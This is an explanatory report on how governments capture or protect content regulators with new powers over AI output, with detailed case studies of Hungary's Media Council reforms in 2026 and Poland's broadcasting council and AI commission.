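# Keeping AI content regulators independent of governments

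## What independence means, and what AI changes

A content regulator is a public body with legal power over what media, platforms or AI systems publish or produce. Examples are Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting, telecoms and online safety in the United Kingdom, and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations in the United States. For most of their history, such bodies dealt with broadcasters. In the past few years, governments and parliaments have begun to give powers over AI to these regulators and to some agencies that previously had little to do with media. Those powers cover AI-generated content (text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered) and the labels on it. In some places they also cover model behaviour, which means how an AI model responds to its users, including what it refuses and how it treats political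 subjects.

Two thirds of British adults and an even larger share of children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A party that controlled the regulator of these services could distort what voters read about its record and its opponents. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2026), a Canadian human rights group, describes political interference as historically the main concern about media regulators in many countries.

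### Why ministers stand at a distance

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2000)23 on the independence and functions of regulatory authorities* (2000) is a good guide to what a broadcasting regulator does, or should do. The Council is a human rights organisation that includes nearly every European state, and its recommendations are not binding. A broadcasting regulator awards licences after a public call for tenders, using criteria set by law. It checks whether broadcasters follow the law and the terms of their licences, hears complaints, and punishes breaches, starting with a warning and only after giving the broadcaster a hearing. Courts can review its decisions. It may examine programmes only after broadcast, because vetting them beforehand would be censorship.

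A minister is a bad choice to license and fine broadcasters, because the minister's party gains from friendly coverage and loses from hostile coverage. Irion and Radu (2013), in *Delegation to independent regulatory authorities in the media sector*, describe the usual European solution since the 1980s, a body with its own legal powers that is separate from the ministries and whose members are not elected and do not answer to elected politicians. Central banks and financial regulators used this model first. Critics object that such bodies escape democratic control.

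Companies have their own reason to want regulators to be independent of governments. A firm that builds a network cannot get its money back, and once it has spent the money, a government can change the rules at the firm's expense. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) argues that firms anticipate this and invest less unless something makes the government's promises believable. A regulator that outlasts elections can make them believable. The argument applies fairly directly to AI, because a developer that tunes its model to suit one government's idea of neutrality may have to retune it after the next election.

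Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adds a more self-interested motive: a government that expects to lose office may delegate to limit what its successor can do. Irion and Radu point out, however, that the successor can rewrite the statute.

### How a government gets its way

The simplest way for a government to control a regulator is to appoint board members who share its views. Then it never needs to give them an order. When the Council of Europe surveyed its member states for the *Declaration of the Committee of Ministers* (2008), it found a number of countries where one state authority, such as the head of state, chose the board alone, often without clear criteria. In some states, critics frequently accused board members of acting for whoever had appointed them. Lawmakers have tried several remedies. Staggered terms end in different years so that no one can replace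 the whole board at once. Supermajority appointment usually requires the support of two thirds of parliament. Party quotas reserve seats for nominees of particular parties or of government and opposition.

Under removal at will, a minister or president can dismiss a sitting member for any reason. Removal for cause limits dismissal to listed grounds, such as misconduct. The Council's 2000 text allows dismissal for a conflict of interest, incapacity, or a serious offence after a final court judgment, and gives the member a right of appeal. Protection can go too far. Some states allowed no dismissal at all, and in at least one of them nobody could remove members over licensing decisions that allegedly broke national law.

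Governments can also influence regulators through their funding, which is slower but effective. Regulators told the Council of Europe that some governments had gone back on agreed funding plans or used budgets as leverage in political fights. Lacourt (2025), in *The independence of national regulatory authorities*, finds that the media regulator draws on the state budget in 29 of 34 European jurisdictions and has no other income in seven of them. Industry fees are an alternative, but they tie the regulator's income to the firms it supervises and may not cover its costs in a weak market.

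A government can also change the mandate, meaning what the regulator must judge. A conduct mandate covers acts that a law can define without weighing opinions, such as failing to label a deepfake. A viewpoint mandate requires the regulator to decide whether content is biased, balanced or true. A party therefore has much more to gain from capturing a regulator that defines bias than one that enforces a labelling rule.

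Britain shows how ministers can gain the power to write the rules themselves. In March 2026, two ministers described a clause that lets the Secretary of State bring more AI services under online safety law by regulation and give Ofcom new functions to match (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). They argued that this would leave time to consult and let the government move quickly. The bill became law on 29 April (UK government, 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). The clause concerns illegal content and criminal offences, so it falls well short of a power over opinions. The objection is to how the rules are made. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, told Tech Policy Press that the government's amendments amounted to about a third of the original Act, and that ministers could add as many unforeseen rules as they wished (*UK Seeks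 More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

Directions are orders to the regulator, or a power to overrule it. The Council of Europe recommends that members take instructions from nobody and that outside supervision cover only legality and accounts. Practice is looser than this standard. Hanretty and Koop (2012) note in *Shall the law set them free?* that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad statutory powers for emergencies, without expecting them to be used regularly. A minister can still use such a power after decades of disuse.

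A government can get around every protection above by abolishing the regulator, because a fixed term doesn't protect members of a body that no longer exists. France, Ireland, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovakia have all replaced their media regulators with new ones, and Estonia, Finland and Sweden have merged theirs with other agencies. Lacourt attributes these changes to the needs of a changing sector, and telecoms and television have converged. But a government could give the same reason when its real aim is to get around those protections.

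Officials may bypass the regulator altogether through informal pressure, meaning requests or threats that aim to change content without a formal, reviewable decision. They need no board or statute to do this.

### Independence in law and in practice

Hanretty and Koop define an agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes its daily decisions free of politicians' threats and inducements, and without weighing their preferences. Under the last condition, a board that guesses what the minister wants and does it has lost its independence, even if nobody in government contacted it.

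Independence in law consists of the protections in the statute or constitution, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal. Independence in practice means that the regulator makes decisions without following the government's wishes. A regulator can have either without the other. In some countries, politicians ignore legal protections they find inconvenient. In others, the law provides little protection but politicians respect the regulator's independence by custom. The Council of Europe found no clear link between how detailed a country's rules were and how independently its regulator behaved. It credited a "culture of independence" in which politicians leave the regulator alone even when no law requires them to.

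Statutes can still matter, even though some regulators did well without formal autonomy. Nearly all of those regulators were in old democracies with little corruption, open administration and a lively press, and a country without those things cannot create them by law. Custom also lasts only as long as each new government chooses to keep it. Hanretty and Koop found that legal protection went with more independence in practice across Western Europe, though none of the seven sectors they studied was the media. They also expected politicians to interfere most in the areas they care about most, and politicians care a great deal about how the media cover them.

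### Two kinds of capture

Political capture means control of a regulator by the government or a party. The literature on industry capture is older. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define industry capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed feared weak rules or none. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the expert named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems get attention, as a channel of influence. Jobs are another channel, and over half of the regulators surveyed by the OECD, an association of mostly rich economies, put no restrictions on where professional staff had worked before or could work afterwards.

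Protecting a regulator from one kind of capture, by government or by industry, may expose it to the other. Industry fees, for example, free a regulator from relying on the treasury but make it depend on the firms it regulates. Hanretty and Koop discuss the idea that closeness to industry strengthens an agency against politicians. Accusations of capture also need careful treatment, because companies sometimes make them when it suits them, as Wei and colleagues observe. An AI developer that dislikes a rule has an incentive to call the regulator partisan.

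### Who now has power over AI output

Broadcast and online safety regulators are the most familiar of the new authorities. Ofcom can demand information from a service within its remit, fine it up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to order internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it searches several websites or databases, lets users share content with one another, or can produce pornography. So when people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, Ofcom could investigate the social network X, where the images spread, but not the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service. On 8 December 2026 ministers opened a consultation on closing that gap using the power they had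 taken in the spring.

Existing media regulators elsewhere in Europe are also taking on digital work. In eleven EU countries, by Lacourt's list, the media regulator serves as coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It brings to that role whatever independence it had, or lacked, in regulating television.

Consumer agencies can order companies to stop deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed applying that power to chatbots whose answers reflect "ideological objectives", Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Fentonmiller (2026), criticising the theory in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, summarises it as the claim that buyers expect the most accurate answer, so undisclosed steering deceives them. To enforce this, the agency would have to decide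 which answers are accurate, which would turn a consumer law into a rule about which views chatbots may express. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, creates a further set of authorities in each member state. They can order a company to correct a system that breaks the Act or to take it off the market. Article 50, the main provision on content, requires AI-generated material to be marked, which is mostly a conduct mandate.

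In some countries a ministry or another arm of the executive holds the power directly, so there is no independence from the government to protect. Indian ministries can order platforms to block content. China has gone furthest. Developers there need a licence before they release a model, and their training data must embody "core socialist values", according to the *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups.

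### What is different about AI

China is unusual in requiring a licence for AI services. Most AI services elsewhere launch without one, whereas broadcasters need a licence to use scarce frequencies. Without licensing, governments lose the most direct threat they can make against a station, which is to refuse renewal. Useful procedure is lost too, because a licensing decision has published criteria and a date, and the loser can challenge it in court. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers has to find another way to apply pressure, through consumer law, safety law, government contracts or a private conversation.

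Broadcasts are also public. Everyone receives the same programme, a recording exists, and any viewer can complain about it. A chatbot writes each answer on request for a single reader. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport concedes in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that private conversations, which often last for hours, make harm harder for regulators to find. No regulator could read all the answers, so regulators will tend to regulate the training data, tuning and filters of the system that produces them. This is hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe's rule that regulators look at programmes only after broadcast, because a requirement about how a model must treat a subject takes effect before anyone has asked a question. The problem is small for a labelling duty, but a duty of political balance comes close to the prior control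 that European broadcasting standards rule out.

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through training and partly through standing instructions, which the model receives with each conversation and users normally do not see. Adding a few lines to these instructions can alter millions of answers by the next day. If a minister gets a television documentary pulled, the producer and the newsroom know, and there is a gap in the schedule. If a developer softens its chatbot's account of a corruption case after a call from the same minister, each user sees one plausible answer and has nothing to compare it with. The Global Network Initiative warns of this kind of pressure, known as jawboning, in which officials threaten regulation or withhold benefits until a company changes its model. Protections for a regulator's board would not prevent this pressure, because the board is not involved.

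Unlike television, a chatbot lets any outsider ask it the same few hundred political questions every week and keep the replies, so a sudden shift should show up in the record. Finding out who wanted the shift is harder, because a telephone call, unlike a formal order, usually leaves no document that a court can examine.

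## Hungary: capture through lawful appointments

Hungary's Media Council had strong legal protections from politicians. Parliament elected its members by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms, and the law barred anyone from giving them instructions. Yet from 2010 to 2026 every member owed their seat to Fidesz, the party of prime minister Viktor Orbán, which had followed the appointment rules. The government that replaced Orbán in 2026 ended the members' terms early by statute. The opposition says one party's control has replaced another's.

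### The rules of 2010

Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP), won just over two thirds of the seats in April 2010, enough to amend Hungary's constitution. The new majority then created a single "converged" regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH), through an act of 10 August, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. The NMHH replaced separate regulators for broadcasting and telecoms, whose leaders lost their posts. Its Media Council supervises television and radio. The bill described both the NMHH and the Media Council as autonomous. A second law at the end of the year, the Media Act, filled in the details.

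Parliament chose four of the five members in two steps. First, a committee with one MP from each parliamentary group drew up a list of candidates, with each MP's vote weighted by the size of the group. The committee had to try for a unanimous list, but if that failed, two thirds of the weighted votes were enough. The whole parliament then voted, and candidates needed the votes of two thirds of the MPs present.

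The fifth seat belonged to the chair. The prime minister appointed the head of the NMHH, who automatically became the only candidate to chair the council. From 2013 the president of the republic made the appointment, but still on the prime minister's proposal.

A party with two thirds of the seats could therefore pass its own list through the committee over other parties' objections and then elect it in the chamber. Opposition MPs voted at both stages and lost. A two-thirds rule forces parties to compromise only while no party has two thirds of the seats. In *Tisza’s victory offers historic opportunity for media freedom reform in Hungary* (2026), the International Press Institute (IPI), a network of journalists that campaigns for press freedom, writes that Fidesz repeatedly abused its majority to fill all five seats.

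The 1996 broadcasting law, by contrast, gave every parliamentary group at least one nominee. A post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog argues that the 2010 reforms removed the guarantee of pluralism in the media authority, and that many of the later problems came from the rules themselves, not just from how politicians used them.

In Hungary, long terms protected Fidesz's choices of regulators from changes in parliament, though such terms are supposed to protect regulators from the government of the day. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015 and did not regain it until 2018, but this did not affect the council because the members elected in 2010 still had years to serve. In 2021 the chair, Mónika Karas, stepped down about a year early, before the 2022 election. Her successor, the media lawyer András Koltay, received a new nine-year term that would have run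 to 2030.

Some of this may have breached EU law, which requires media regulators to be independent. The Hungarian media research group Mérték (2026) concluded that the rules for appointing the council's chair, even as written, fell short of the EU's audiovisual media directive. But the rules stayed in force until Fidesz lost power.

### What the council did

The council's most direct power is over radio, because it runs the tenders for frequencies. Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station, gave critics of the government a lot of airtime. In 2011 the council awarded the station's frequency to a little-known company, and Klubrádió got a seven-year licence on a different frequency only after a long court fight.

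That licence expired on 14 February 2021. The council had refused in September 2020 to renew it, on the ground that Klubrádió had repeatedly infringed the Media Act, including by filing late reports on its programme quotas. A Budapest court upheld the refusal days before the licence ran out, and the station moved to the internet. The council also rejected Klubrádió's bid in the new tender for the same frequency, calling it invalid.

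The authority argued that the council had merely applied the Media Act, which ruled out renewal for a station with repeated infringements, and a court had agreed. This is a serious defence, since a rule without discretion leaves little room for bias. But the same parliamentary majority that elected the council had written the rule. Because few broadcasters have a perfect record, a rule that takes away a frequency for late paperwork is also useful to anyone looking for a reason to silence a station.

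The European Commission sued Hungary, arguing that the refusal was disproportionate and that the council had applied the law in a discriminatory way. The EU Court of Justice ruled against Hungary more than four years after Klubrádió had gone off the air. By then Hungary had held its 2022 general election without the station on FM radio.

The council also influenced television and the press through its role in reviewing mergers. In 2017 it refused consent when RTL, a large private broadcaster outside the Fidesz camp, tried to buy the publisher of the news site 24.hu. It cited media diversity, a concern an independent regulator might have shared. A year later, owners friendly to Fidesz transferred more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, KESMA. The government declared by decree that this merger was of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by both the competition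 authority and the Media Council, even though the council was friendly to the government.

According to IPI, most of the council's frequency tender decisions over the past decade also favoured outlets aligned with Fidesz, and the authority often put pro-government interests first in mergers. IPI makes the claim in an opinion article and gives no count, so it is weaker evidence than the Klubrádió judgment. IPI also cites an estimate that Fidesz controlled 80% of the media market, directly or indirectly. The council was only one cause of that control. State advertising went to friendly outlets, public television was a government mouthpiece, and Fidesz allies bought private media.

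### The law of June 2026

Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, won a two-thirds majority in the election of 12 April 2026. It submitted a media bill on 12 June, and parliament passed it on 23 June by 145 votes to 39. The far-right party Mi Hazánk voted with Tisza, and Fidesz and KDNP voted against, according to Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes law dismantling Orban's public media system* (2026).

The main provisions took effect on 27 June and ended the mandates of all five council members, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The five had held an ordinary meeting only a month earlier, according to the minutes (NMHH, *Jegyzőkönyv*, 2026). Koltay also headed the wider authority, and he lost that post on 1 July on the prime minister's proposal (Barta, *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentették az NMHH elnökét*, 2026).

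According to Daily News Hungary, the first version of the bill kept a council of five, with two government nominees, two opposition nominees and a chair. The final law has seven seats, so each of the three opposition groups in parliament, Fidesz, KDNP and Mi Hazánk, could nominate one member.

| | 2010 rules | June 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five | Seven |
| Nominations | A committee where votes depend on party size | Three by government parties, three by the opposition |
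| Chair | The prime minister's choice as head of the NMHH | Open competition, then a vote in parliament |
| Election | Two thirds of MPs present | Two thirds of MPs present |
| Terms | Nine years | Four years, and five for the chair |

Daily News Hungary notes that the new law also bars anyone who has held party office or done other political work in the past five years. The old law let the prime minister pick the head of the authority, who then became chair of the council. Now parliament elects the chair first, and the president of the republic then appoints the same person to head the NMHH. ma.hu's *Pont került a végére, ki vezeti a médiahatóságot a következő években* (2026) reports that the prime minister still proposes and countersigns that second appointment.

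### Who sits on the council now

Eleven people applied to be chair and presented their plans at public hearings. Professional organisations on the nominating committee backed four of them, and MPs voted only on those four, according to Ancsy (2026), in *Polyák Gábort javasolta a médiatanács elnökének az Országgyűlés szakbizottsága*. Tisza could not install anyone else at this stage, which is an improvement on the old procedure.

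The winner was Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer and university teacher who had long been a leading figure at Mérték and a critic of the Orbán system. On 22 September parliament elected him by 132 votes to 52. It also elected Tisza's three nominees, the lawyers Márta Bencsik, Bea Judit Bodrogi and Krisztina Nagy, with 186 or 187 votes each and none against, so many of the MPs who had just opposed Polyák must have supported them. Parliament also elected Mi Hazánk's nominee, the energy lawyer Máté Tóth.

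The nominees of Fidesz and KDNP both lost, and the two parties' MPs walked out of the chamber. infoGyőr's *Megválasztották a médiatanács elnökét és négy tagját* (2026) reports 72 votes for Fidesz's László Szabó and 95 against, and 78 for KDNP's Ferenc Pindroch and 84 against. Under the new rules, a rejected nominee with at least a third of the votes gets a second ballot. In that ballot, on 13 October, the nominees' support fell to 52 and 53 votes, according to Ancsy's *Egy tagot választottak a Médiatanácsba* (2026). Both parties then had to propose someone else. The opposition called the vote a mockery of democracy, according to the headline of Szántó's *A demokrácia megcsúfolásáról beszél az ellenzék a Médiatanács tagjainak választása után* (2026).

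On the same day, Parliament voted 189 to one to replace Tóth with András Radetzky, a university teacher and former radio manager whom Mi Hazánk had put forward. Tóth had resigned because he became a vice-president of the party at the end of September, and council members cannot hold party office. The conflict-of-interest rule worked here, although MPs had elected Tóth after he announced that he was running for the party post.

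KDNP's second nominee, István Boór-Gőblyös, a former managing director of Hungarian Radio, won unanimous support in parliament's culture committee on 19 October, as Gondola's *A KDNP jelöltjét támogatta, a Fideszét leszavazta a művelődési bizottság* (2026) reports, and parliament elected him that day. The committee rejected Fidesz's second nominee at the same meeting. On 23 November it split four to four, with three abstentions, on Fidesz's third, the university teacher József Perlaky-Papp, so his nomination failed. By then, according to Gondola's *Nem támogatták a Fidesz jelöltjét a médiatanácsba* (2026), parliament had filled six of the seven seats. The empty one belongs to Fidesz, which governed the country until the spring.

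The council's next decisions may reach well beyond radio. The NMHH coordinates enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in Hungary, and at the hearings Boór-Gőblyös promised to pay particular attention to AI, while Perlaky-Papp proposed developing a code of ethics for AI with the profession. Neither described a power to judge what a chatbot says. But if parliament ever creates one, this body is an obvious place to put it, and the dispute over seats would then matter for AI as well.

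### What press freedom groups wanted

IPI (2026) welcomed the law as an important first step. In a preliminary assessment, it described the law as a "rule-of-law oriented effort" to dismantle a captured system and said it appeared to match key parts of the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's law on media independence. IPI accepted that there was a reason to move quickly after the election. But parliament had passed the bill in eleven days without public consultation, and IPI asked the government to consult journalists and civil society on the wider reform it had promised for the autumn. IPI also wanted a parliamentary working group and new rules on state advertising, media ownership and concentration.

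The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a New York press freedom group, was more cautious. In *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), it called Koltay's removal significant but said that replacing a person does not create an independent regulator, and that the appointment process would be the real test. CPJ asked for a public timetable, consultation at every stage, and open, merit-based appointments protected from party influence. Its Europe representative, Attila Mong, warned that simply replacing one party's control with another's would waste the opportunity.

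### Repair or repetition?

The argument for ending the mandates early is that Fidesz's nominees would otherwise have kept awarding frequencies and ruling on mergers after voters had removed Fidesz. Parliament had elected the four ordinary members in December 2019, so their terms ran to late 2028. Tisza could have replaced them under the old rules once those terms expired, but until then, for more than half its time in office, it would have faced a council chosen by its defeated opponent. Koltay would have remained chair until 2030. Fixed terms deserve respect because they keep regulators independent, but on this view they no longer deserve it when a party has used them to lock in its control. Removing members one by one for misconduct would hardly have solved the problem, since most of what the council did was legal under Hungarian law.

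Tisza can also point out that it gave up power. It could have kept the 2010 rules, which were better suited to capture, and filled all five seats itself, as Fidesz had. Instead it wrote a law that reserves three of the seven seats for opposition nominees and opens the chair to applicants whom professional bodies have screened.

The argument against the dismissals is that Fidesz did much the same in 2010. It too won two thirds, passed a law that replaced the existing regulators, and described the new one as autonomous. If a new majority may end terms whenever it judges the regulator captured, fixed terms give regulators little protection. EU case law restricts the practice for that reason. Magyar accused Koltay of helping to sustain the old propaganda system, but the law dismissed all five members together, with no individual findings. The next party to win two thirds could make the same accusation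 against Polyák and cite 2026 as precedent.

Other steps by the new government add to the worry. On 27 May, a month before the members lost their seats, Magyar Hírlap, which also covered Polyák's swearing-in (*Hivatalba lépett az NMHH elnöke*, 2026), reported that the NMHH would get a budget commissioner. *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (Szakacs, 2026) reports that the June bill put the culture minister in charge of public media until new managers arrived. These measures may be sensible for a transition, but money and temporary ministerial control are also classic ways to put pressure on a media body.

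The opposition has a right to nominate candidates for the reserved seats on the Media Council, but each nominee still needs two thirds of the votes, and Tisza's MPs can refuse. By late November Fidesz had put forward three people without success. When parliament elected a separate supervisory board for public media on 8 September, Tisza's Márk Radnai said that his party could not yet support the opposition's candidates because it would not let through people who had taken an active part in the propaganda machine of the past 16 years (Népszava, *Megszavazta a parlament a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait*, 2026). That is a fair worry about some candidates, but a government party that decides which opposition nominees are acceptable is choosing part of the opposition's representation.

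The record is still clearly better than under Fidesz. Two of the six sitting members came from opposition parties, compared with none before, and Tisza showed in the KDNP vote that it would accept a nominee from Orbán's old alliance. But Tisza's three nominees and a chair elected against Fidesz's votes make up a majority of the full council. The council's independence will depend largely on the chair.

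Polyák's first statements were encouraging. He told Népszava, in *Polyák Gábor* (2026), that how people vote must not matter when the council judges an application. He also wants clear criteria for the new Press Fund, which is meant to support quality journalism and independent newsrooms, so that nobody can accuse the council of making arbitrary grants. His concern is justified, because a partisan council could easily bend its judgments of what counts as "quality" or "independent". Yet Népszava ran an earlier interview with him under a headline stating the view that people who had served the old system by name and face had no place in democratic media. Journalists at pro-Fidesz outlets may reasonably doubt that he will give them a neutral hearing.

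Hungary has also tried giving every party seats on its media regulator, and this did not make the regulator independent. In 2009, under the 1996 law, the broadcasting commission took two national radio frequencies from their holders and gave the frequencies to companies with links to the Socialists and to Fidesz. The commission's chair resigned in protest. In *On the Renewal of Media Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Bernát Török urges lawmakers to learn from all thirty years of Hungarian media governance, and expects that building a culture committed to pluralism will be harder than writing the law.

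The six ordinary members' new four-year terms are about as long as a parliament's, so the parliament elected in 2030 will be able to replace nearly all of them at once. This prevents a defeated party from keeping control of the council, as Fidesz could have done, but it also gives the election's winner a new council within months. Staggered terms would have avoided both problems. Tisza could also still change the rule on opposition seats so that parliament may reject a nominee only on grounds written into the law, such as recent party office, and a court hears disputes. Fidesz would then have its seat, and Tisza would give up a veto that its successor could otherwise use against Tisza's own nominees.

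## Poland: a protected broadcasting council and a new AI commission

Poland's National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT), which licenses and fines radio and television stations, changed little after the change of government in December 2023. It kept the members chosen by the defeated Law and Justice party (PiS), whose terms run until 2028. Hungary's new majority could end its regulators' terms by statute in 2026 because it held two thirds of parliament, but Donald Tusk's coalition in Poland had only a simple majority, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto its laws. In 2026 the same Polish parliament set up a second regulator, for AI, and gave its chair similar protection.

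### Three appointing bodies

*Chapter IX* of the constitution lets the Sejm (the lower house), the Senate and the president appoint KRRiT's members, and bars members from belonging to a political party. The Sejm's *Broadcasting Act* (2022), a consolidated text of a 1992 law, gives the Sejm two appointments, the Senate one and the president two. Members serve six years and cannot have a second full term. The council passes resolutions by a two-thirds majority of its five seats, which means four votes.

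Only the body that appointed a KRRiT member can remove that member, and only for resignation, lasting ill health, a final conviction for a deliberate crime, a false screening statement, or a breach of the Broadcasting Act confirmed by the State Tribunal, a court that tries senior officials. All five members' terms also end within 14 days if both chambers of parliament reject KRRiT's annual report and the president agrees.

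Lawmakers split the appointments to stop any one party from taking over the council, according to a study of Polish public media from FES, a German political foundation. The split works only while different parties control the appointing bodies.

### How PiS filled the council

The original design's second safeguard was staggered terms. According to KRRiT's own history, the council had nine members, a third of whom were replaced every two years. PiS won the parliamentary and presidential elections in autumn 2005, and a law of 29 December ended all nine terms the next day. The new council had five members whose terms ran concurrently.

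Civic Platform, Tusk's party, was the next to replace the whole council. In 2010 both chambers rejected KRRiT's annual report, and an acting president from the party agreed to end the members' terms more than a year early. The five new members served their full six years, until August 2016. By then PiS held the Sejm, the Senate and the presidency, so it filled all five seats between July and September without breaking any rule. Under the old staggered system it could have filled only about a third of the seats in one round.

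By the next round of appointments, in 2022, PiS had lost the Senate. The Sejm appointed Maciej Świrski, who became chair, and Agnieszka Glapiak. Duda appointed Hanna Karp and Marzena Paczuska, and the opposition's Senate majority appointed Tadeusz Kowalski. That gave PiS's appointees four votes out of five, exactly the number needed to pass a resolution.

### Public media, TVN and the licence fee

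PiS took over public television by moving one of KRRiT's most important powers elsewhere while the council's members kept their seats. An amendment passed in December 2015 ended KRRiT's role in choosing the supervisory boards of public media and abolished the management boards' fixed four-year term, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The treasury minister made the appointments for the next few months. In June 2016 parliament gave the job to a new body, the National Media Council, with three members elected by the Sejm and two appointed by the president from opposition nominees. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that excluding KRRiT was unconstitutional, but PiS left the law unchanged.

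KRRiT's best-known clashes were with TVN, an American-owned private broadcaster whose news channel, TVN24, was critical of PiS. In December 2017 the council fined TVN 1.48 million zł (about €350,000) over TVN24's reports on protests in and around parliament a year earlier, saying they had promoted illegal acts and encouraged behaviour that endangered public safety. The US State Department criticised the fine, and the council withdrew it in January 2018. To impose the fine, the council had to judge how a news channel reported on the opposition, which is the kind of decision a viewpoint mandate requires.

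The second clash was over a delayed licence renewal. TVN24 applied in February 2020, and KRRiT approved the renewal on 22 September 2021, four days before the old licence expired. Some members had questioned whether TVN's American owner could lawfully control the station through a Dutch company. That was a real legal question, but it hardly needed 19 months. Meanwhile, PiS was pushing a bill through parliament that would have forced the owner to sell its majority stake. Duda vetoed it in December 2021. Delay is an effective form of pressure because it is harder for a station to go to court when there is no refusal to challenge.

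After the 2023 election, the council's PiS appointees faced a hostile government. In December 2023 the new culture minister used company law to replace the managers of public television and radio, bypassing the National Media Council and its PiS majority. Świrski then withheld licence-fee money from the broadcasters, arguing that their new management was legally in dispute. Courts had not settled that dispute, but his decision also put financial pressure on stations that had just stopped supporting PiS.

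### The case against the chair

The coalition could not use the annual report to end the members' terms without the president's consent, so in July 2025 the Sejm voted to put Świrski on trial before the State Tribunal. The vote suspended him from office. Rzeczpospolita's *Małgorzata Manowska nie zapłaci kary. Trybunał Stanu zamknął sprawę* (2026) lists the charges: blocking about 300 million zł (€70 million) of licence-fee money, blocking licences for TVN, TVN24 and the radio stations TOK FM and Radio ZET, and failing to carry out audience research.

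Days before the vote, the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that an absolute majority of deputies was not enough to indict a KRRiT member and that an indictment could not bring automatic suspension. The Center for Fundamental Rights' *Current Hybrid Assault on Media Freedom in Poland* (2025), from a Hungarian institute close to Fidesz, presents the ruling as a defence of free speech. The coalition does not recognise the tribunal's rulings because it regards some of the judges appointed under PiS as unlawfully seated. Even so, the ruling raised a serious concern, because a parliamentary majority that can suspend a regulator before trial can in effect dismiss them if the trial never takes place.

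The trial has barely begun. In March 2026 a three-judge panel asked the full State Tribunal whether its chair, Małgorzata Manowska, could lawfully choose benches by drawing lots under an order she had issued. The panel fined her 3,000 zł three times for not convening the full tribunal. A different panel cancelled the fines in July, and her successor had still not convened the full tribunal by late September. A year after the Sejm's vote, the tribunal had not settled the main bench, according to Press' *Wniosek o pociągnięcie Świrskiego do odpowiedzialności ugrzązł w Trybunale Stanu*.

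The suspension did not give the coalition control of the council either. Polish Radio's *Polish media regulator ousts chairman Maciej Świrski* (2025) reports that the remaining members replaced Świrski as chair with Glapiak, another PiS appointee. PiS's side had three of the four active members, but it could no longer pass resolutions alone, because a resolution still needs four votes and Kowalski could withhold his.

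The culture ministry's proposed reform would largely restore the system of 1993. IPI's *Poland Opinion on EMFA reform of Broadcasting Law* (2026) describes a council of nine members, four chosen by the Sejm, two by the Senate and three by the president, with a third replaced every two years. Anyone who had belonged to a party in the past five years or stood on a party list in the past ten would be ineligible. MFRR's *Poland*, an opinion from a coalition of press freedom groups, welcomes the plan and notes that KRRiT has repeatedly been politicised. The reform still has to become law, and the president can veto it.

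### The veto of the Digital Services Act law

President Karol Nawrocki, who won the 2025 election with PiS's backing, vetoed a bill on 9 January 2026 to apply the EU's Digital Services Act in Poland. The bill would have let the head of the telecoms office, UKE, order platforms to block posts that broke certain criminal laws, and given KRRiT the same power over video platforms.

Nawrocki called this administrative censorship and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. An official would decide first, and the author would then have 14 days to object, which Nawrocki considered no substitute for real control by a court. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, accused him of vetoing protection for children and for families exposed to disinformation. Supporters of the bill pointed out that it covered only content that was already illegal and that authors could take their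 objections to court.

Nawrocki had a point about blocking posts before a court reviews them, since a blocked campaign post may stop mattering long before a judge restores it. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a court order to block political speech, or a court ruling within a day or two. His objection to government control is weaker, because the bill gave part of the power to KRRiT, where his own side had most of the votes. The coalition lacked the three-fifths majority in the Sejm needed to override his veto.

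### The AI commission

Six months later Nawrocki signed a law creating the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI), which enforces the EU's AI Act in Poland. Most of the Polish law took effect on 11 August 2026. The commission can inspect companies, rule on breaches, and withdraw an AI system from the market or restrict its use, as IT w Administracji reported when the bill reached the Sejm. It has no general power to order a post removed, which may help explain why the president treated this law differently.

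Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the official text, gives the commission seven members: a chair, two deputies whom the chair appoints after an open competition, and one member each from the consumer and competition office, the financial supervisor, UKE and KRRiT. The commission must cooperate with KRRiT on AI systems that generate images, audio or video, where broadcasters and video platforms are involved. KRRiT, the council that fined TVN, therefore has some influence over the regulation of AI-generated content, but only one of the commission's seven votes.

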